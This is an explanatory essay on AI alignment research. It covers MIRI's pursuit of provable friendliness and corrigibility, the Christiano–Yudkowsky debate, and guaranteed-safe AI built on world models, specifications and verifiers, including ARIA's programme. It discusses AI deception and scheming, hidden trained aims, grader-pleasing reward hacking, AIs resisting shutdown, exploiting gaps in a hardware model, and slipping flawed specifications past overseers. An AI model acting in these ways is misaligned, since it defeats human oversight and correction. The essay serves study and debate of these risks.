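In an online debate about whether powerful AI needs guarantees as strong as proof, one participant argued that nobody can expect to prove that an AI will be beneficial, but that people might prove supporting claims, such as limits on certain errors in how it learns. The participant thought the danger justified a high standard of evidence, and saw no reason to expect that every type of failure possible in a very capable system would appear first in weaker ones.

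The follow-up to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's tiling theorem drops the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, which is some evidence that the theory can still advance. But its agents still choose by comparing expected utilities, and the results do not show how to find such a comparison inside a trained network.

### Did the pessimism come from one failed programme?

Paul Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI and reviewed its research for Open Philanthropy, answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed that AI might deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that training an AI on a reward doesn't generally make it want that reward, and that no current alignment plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed that companies could probably build valuable AI products without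 solving alignment, so their failures would not force them to solve it in time.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was confident that alignment is difficult "based largely on his own experiences working on the problem", even though society had spent very little effort on it. He added that MIRI would probably fail to make much progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Yudkowsky had argued against correctable AI partly because MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. Christiano thought this was not much evidence that the idea was unworkable.

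How strongly MIRI's failure suggests that no good formula exists depends on how likely MIRI was to find one if it did exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a good formula exists. If MIRI's few researchers had one chance in ten of finding it, their failure should lower that estimate only to about 68%. If they had seven chances in ten, the estimate should fall to about 41%. The lower chance seems more realistic for a small team working on the problem part-time. The 2015 theorem is stronger evidence because it shows exactly why one method fails to keep the shutdown button in an agent's successors, but it does not rule out other methods.

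Soares had already rejected a related charge in *A central AI alignment problem*, another 2022 essay. He wrote that it was "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought the technical problem extraordinarily hard. He considered it about as hard as other serious scientific problems, and was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the parts that seemed central to him. He summed this up in the essay on other people's plans as "death by problem not assailed".

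This answers part of the charge. A person can think a problem is solvable and also that nobody will solve it in time. Most of the technical arguments in *AGI Ruin* concern evolution, training and the difficulty of checking what a smarter system is doing, and they could be right even if MIRI had never existed. But Soares does not explain in his answer how he knew which parts of the problem were central. He judged that from his own picture of how minds work, which he had developed during the same research.

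Christiano also disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that an AI would pass quickly from a safe level of ability to a dangerous one. He expected training to continue as ability gradually rose. Soares imagined the researcher Vivek Hebbar making a similar argument, that if every adjustment during training teaches the AI a little about both how to succeed and what to aim for, a good enough measure of success should teach it both. Soares replied that an AI might gain much of its ability in other ways, as people gained most of theirs from books and culture rather than from their genes. Neither side could point to an AI that had gone from a safe level of ability to a dangerous one.

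They also drew different lessons from biology. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as the one known case of selection producing general intelligence, and humans did not end up sharing evolution's "goal". Christiano preferred to compare training to animal breeding, because developers can choose what they select for. He thought people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least up to the current range of human ability. He thought the process might keep working far beyond that range if the smartest of the friendly ones kept running it carefully. Breeding is the better comparison for deliberate selection, but it does not remove Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that behaves well because it is being watched, since breeders also see only behavior.

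Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he disputed that they can learn little before then. He thought they could, for example, first study an AI's tendency to deceive them. Later experiments support him. Auditors have found a hidden aim that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and Højmark and colleagues measured a model's growing tendency to please its grader during training. These experiments also confirm that a model can learn aims its developers did not intend, as the two men had agreed. It is still unknown whether the lessons will apply to a much more capable system.

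Christiano also predicted that AI would help with research well before it became catastrophically dangerous. In the 2026 verification competition, Claude wrote the program that came second. Such help weakens any forecast based on the pace of a few human mathematicians, including Soares's forecast of a century, but it also speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

### Did the theory ever describe learned systems?

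Other critics thought that more time would not have rescued the theory. One wrote that MIRI had failed partly because it was "philosophically confused" and had made false assumptions about the problem. Another compared it with the Cyc project, arguing that MIRI had treated alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution long after academic AI had mostly stopped expecting intelligence to work that way. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is similarly "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory, but it also expresses unease about relying on weaker AIs to help align stronger ones.

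The comparison with Cyc is only partly fair. Cyc's staff tried to type in what an intelligent system should know, while MIRI's mathematicians studied how an ideal agent should reason about whatever it had learned. A logical inductor, for instance, learns from each new proof. The critics have a better case against the tiling theorems of 2013, in which an agent reads its successor's program and proves that the program is safe.

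Christiano disputed this assumption. He expected early advanced AIs to be so messy that they could understand their own code, or each other's, only as people do, by watching behaviour and using similar tools. If he is right, such an AI would have no proof that its successor was safe, but the Löbian obstacle would not be the reason. He had said earlier that an AI with human-level reasoning might handle stable self-improvement as one more decision under uncertainty, so people might be able to leave that problem to it.

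In their work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant defended the theory as a source of concepts rather than a description of real systems. They thought that if the standard ideas of belief and choice break down even in very simple cases, people lack the right concepts for thinking about advanced AI at all. They did not expect a future AI to fail because it used the wrong logic, and in most cases they did not directly link a puzzle to a particular failure. Their argument is a reasonable motive for research, but it means that researchers cannot test the theorems by looking for the same puzzles in today's models, so supporters need some other way to show that the new concepts are useful.

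Critics and supporters can agree that no existing theorem applies to a large trained network and still disagree about what to do next. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, explained Yudkowsky's position with an analogy. In the analogy, Yudkowsky is worried about ageing, and many people join him but propose treatments for cancer. He might tell them that their work misses the main problem without denying that the treatments work. Ngo argued that people often confuse the question of how hard alignment is with the question of how far current methods can go. By December 2023 Kosoy had traced much of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky to disagreements about how far current methods can go, how quickly AI would improve, and what kinds of argument people should accept.

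### Memory, secrecy and stakes

Much of this evidence comes from people's later accounts of their own past. They have unique knowledge of the work, but knowing how it turned out may affect how they describe it. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* described exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018. After looking up the old messages, the commenter added a correction in January 2026, admitting to having misremembered important details and asking readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. Statements from the time, such as MIRI's 2016 answer about friendliness proofs, are therefore better evidence of what people believed then.

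MIRI's secrecy also makes the later accounts harder to check, a complaint made in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*. Yudkowsky had pointed to some failed papers on corrigibility. Those are public, so readers can judge that failure for themselves, but they can't judge the failure of the private work.

MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* reported in 2017 that Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who had headed its machine-learning agenda, had left. Their departures help explain why that agenda stopped, but they are not evidence that either researcher had rejected the theory, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

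People on both sides also have something to gain. MIRI's recent admission that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" supports its appeal for a halt to AI development. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of Mechanize, an AI company. They said that critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Admissions that go against a person's interests deserve more weight. Soares said that MIRI's main private project had largely failed while he was asking donors for support, and Christiano agreed with much of *AGI Ruin* even though this weakened his own case for optimism.

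The title of Barnett and colleagues' essay points to a real difficulty, which is that Soares's view could be true and still give no one a chance to test it in time. Some people told Soares that if he was right, language models should find ethical questions strangely hard to answer, and everyone could change course when that happened. He replied that his view did not predict this, and that he did not expect much more warning than people already had. Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence against his view. Christiano looked for tests elsewhere. He noted that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against the Higgs boson and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano argued that if twenty years of work had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, they should help him predict *something* better than other people could, and offered to make rival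 predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose.

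## Safety programmes that still rely on proof

After MIRI turned to policy, other researchers kept working towards provably safe AI. Most of them wanted to prove claims about what an AI can do or what effects its actions have. Such proofs need not mention the AI's goals, which were the subject of the theorem MIRI originally sought.

### From safe successors to checked actions

This change began while MIRI was still working on tiling agents. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared developing AI to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable but a half-built one is not, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the wood at the end. Omohundro's equivalent of the wood is a series of limited, provably safe AI systems. Each would help people design a more powerful successor and prove it safe. The early systems would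 also help to model human values and forms of government.

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, suggested starting with modest proofs that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and limits its self-improvement so that these constraints still hold. In principle, designers can impose such constraints whatever the system's utility function is.

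The plan also avoids much of the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's idealised parent agent had to trust proofs that its successor had not yet written. Under Omohundro's plan, designers could instead run each new system's safety proof through a short checker that people have inspected. The drawback is that no system may ever replace the checker, and each must supply a proof before it improves itself.

Omohundro still thought an AI's goals mattered, because a system that wanted to break its constraints would look for situations in which the designers' model of the hardware was wrong. Researchers had recently shown that one virtual machine could steal a secret key from another on the same computer by observing a shared cache, although the two were supposed to be isolated. He therefore wanted both an external proof and a utility function that made the system "want" to obey.

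Ten years later, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relied more heavily on the external proof. It proposed that even an AI that nobody understands would have to prove an action safe before any machine carried it out. People could check the proof without trusting the AI, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. Computer chips would run only programs that came with such proofs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar locks. These locks would stop a terrorist group at several separate points if it tried to design, make and spread a virus.

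Tegmark and Omohundro considered neural networks too messy to verify, and expected that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. People would keep control of the specification. They put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and began with easier ones, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. But a system can meet even an easy specification without being secure. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years, during which a proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been valid.

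### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 Tegmark, Omohundro and fifteen other researchers set out a common framework for such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

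Balancing supply and demand on the UK power grid costs over £3 billion a year, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Researchers on the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project say the industry is reluctant to let learned controllers help because the controllers lack safety guarantees.

Suppose a town gets its electricity through one line that can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). A battery in the town holds 35 megawatt-hours and can release up to 20 MW. During a three-hour evening peak, a trained neural network sets the battery's output each hour.

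- **World model:** the town uses between 80 and 110 MW, and the line carries whatever the battery does not supply.
- **Specification:** the line never carries more than 100 MW during the peak.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks each decision against every level of demand the model allows.

In the first hour, the battery must release at least 10 MW, because demand could reach 110 MW. It must also keep 20 MWh for the other two hours, so it can release at most 15 MW. The verifier therefore accepts any decision from 10 to 15 MW. If the network proposes 18 MW, the line would be safe for now but the battery could run out before the peak ends, so the verifier rejects the proposal and a simple backup program releases 10 MW instead.

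This proof uses an invariant, like the one for insertion sort. At the start of each hour, the battery holds at least 10 megawatt-hours for every hour of the peak that remains, and every accepted decision keeps this true. A real grid is too complicated for anyone to write such a condition by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a neural network to propose one, since checking a proposed condition takes much less work than finding it.

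The proof does not depend on why the controller chose 12 MW. The verifier would do the same arithmetic whether the controller was trying to save money, please a grader or prepare an act of sabotage, so people don't need to be able to read the AI. They do need a readable model of the world, but this may be easier to build than a readable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The German research funder DFG describes a project in Munich to build a safety layer of this kind for power systems. Only the layer would need certification, so engineers could replace the AI behind it and the decisions would still be safe.

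### What can be wrong while the proof is valid

If a heatwave pushes the town's demand to 125 MW and the battery releases 10 MW, the line has to carry 115 MW. It may then fail even though the proof was correct, because the world model contained an error.

The specification can also be wrong. If the controller can disconnect customers, it could keep the line below 100 MW by cutting off the hospital and still meet the specification, which doesn't mention hospitals. Ammann adds that people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using. Someone might have changed the safety layer after the verification, for instance.

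An error in the verifier is different because it could mean that the proof itself is invalid. The verifier is the easiest part to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program for checking formal proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can examine it closely even if they cannot follow the proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules about limited properties, such as a limit on a power line, are at level 3. A level 7 specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The original Friendly AI would have needed something close to level 7, while the newer programme can produce useful results at level 3. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more, as a utility maximiser often would.

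A safety specification can refer to an AI's internal state, for example by requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for a trained network. A specification about the advice's effects avoids this difficulty, but it requires a model of everything the advice might lead to.

### Dickson's objections

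Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that anyone could build such models. Formal verification derives its guarantees from complete sets of symbolic rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to that. Even if they did, Dickson thought it would be very difficult to get models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world. In the grid example, the logic is simple subtraction, but someone has to establish that demand will stay between 80 and 110 MW.

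Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1/10,000, this bound is 99.8% for a day but 42% for a year. They therefore suggest approving an AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and having a backup system ready to take over.

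Nobody can predict people's behaviour accurately, so one proposal is for the model to allow a range of behaviour and for the verifier to check every case. The guarantee then doesn't depend on an inaccurate prediction, but it can become impossible to obtain. For example, if a town's electricity demand could be anything up to 200 MW, the verifier would reject every plan for using a 20 MW battery.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model might be unreadable, and an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible.

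Some of the disagreement depends on which science the proof relies on. Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a proof's relevance might "go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's best theories are accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. That is a good answer for physics, but theories in biology are much less complete. A DNA synthesiser can refuse a fixed list of sequences by comparing strings of letters, but refusing everything harmful would require a theory of what DNA does in the body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds described one such biological proposal as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of using AI to produce verified software,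 but did not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Dickson also pointed out that engineers have known about these practical limits for decades. One commenter conceded in reply that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties, but argued that stronger attackers would soon make proofs more necessary and that AI would get better at finding them. Another noted that even chip designers, despite enormous effort on verification, still rely on simulation for complex designs as a whole.

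### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the founding document for this area of ARIA's research, Dalrymple (2023) conceded that "formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible" and hoped instead to use such AI to develop specifications and solutions that people could certify.

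The programme began in mid-2024. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. Demonstrations in areas such as energy and clinical trials were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

Progress in AI led ARIA to change this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had ended its search for a team to receive £18 million for specialised machine learning. General AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to a toolkit for writing and checking formal models.

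The programme later dropped the second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, though existing projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, faster progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Open availability undermines the original plan, because a gatekeeper can limit only an AI that has to go through it. In May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now use AI to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for cybersecurity.

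The results ARIA highlighted in mid-2026 were preparatory. A team working on drug supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. Others were developing theory, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory as part of this work. The best evidence for the new focus comes from an older American programme, in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood them.

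In August 2026 ARIA folded *Mathematics for Safe AI* into another research area, *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. ARIA said that the old area's remit continued in full and that no active funding was affected. By December it was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then try to break the software. The reorganisation therefore seems to have changed little. The programme had already made the more important change when it moved from controlling powerful AI to protecting other systems from attack.

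### Does cheap proof revive the older goal?

ARIA's bet that AI would make proofs easy to produce already looks good. In August 2026 Claude took 11 days to produce a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, as Nature reported in *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026). The proof is 13 million lines long, ten times as long as all the seL4 proofs combined. The seL4 proofs took specialists many years, though lines in different proof languages are not directly comparable and Claude had a human proof to follow.

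On 9 September 2026, Lance Fortnow suggested on the blog Computational Complexity that so few theorems in computer science had machine-checked proofs because the formal versions were probably far longer than the human ones. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in the language Lean, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The model had found its proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

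In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read. Lean's developers ran it through their checker and announced full confidence in the proof a day later. The checker relies on a small core program with versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

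This closely resembles the pairing of an inventive AI with a simple verifier that Yudkowsky imagined in 2006. It also removes the practical objection that people would take far too long to verify a million code changes, because AI could now do much of that work.

But Claude had an exact statement to prove, because mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis states. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of friendliness. Even in mathematics, the formal statement can differ from the one people have in mind. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time limit than OpenAI's paper does. The weaker limit still refutes the hypothesis, and experts could easily spot the difference because both versions are precise. A gap between a formal goal and what people want would be much harder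 to see.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. It might show the grid's engineers, for example, that their rule allows the controller to cut off the hospital. People would still have to decide which specification is right. An AI with bad aims could suggest a specification with a gap that serves those aims, even if it could not get a false proof past a sound checker. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, so even this programme depends partly on the AI's aims.

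Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which is itself a theorem, or show where a trained network's goal is represented. Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of rewriting networks as ordinary code could help more. If AI could turn a capable network into a program with a separate goal and decision rule, researchers could again state theorems about what the program is trying to do. For large models this is still only a proposal, and the new program's goal would have to refer to people correctly even as the program's model of the world changed.
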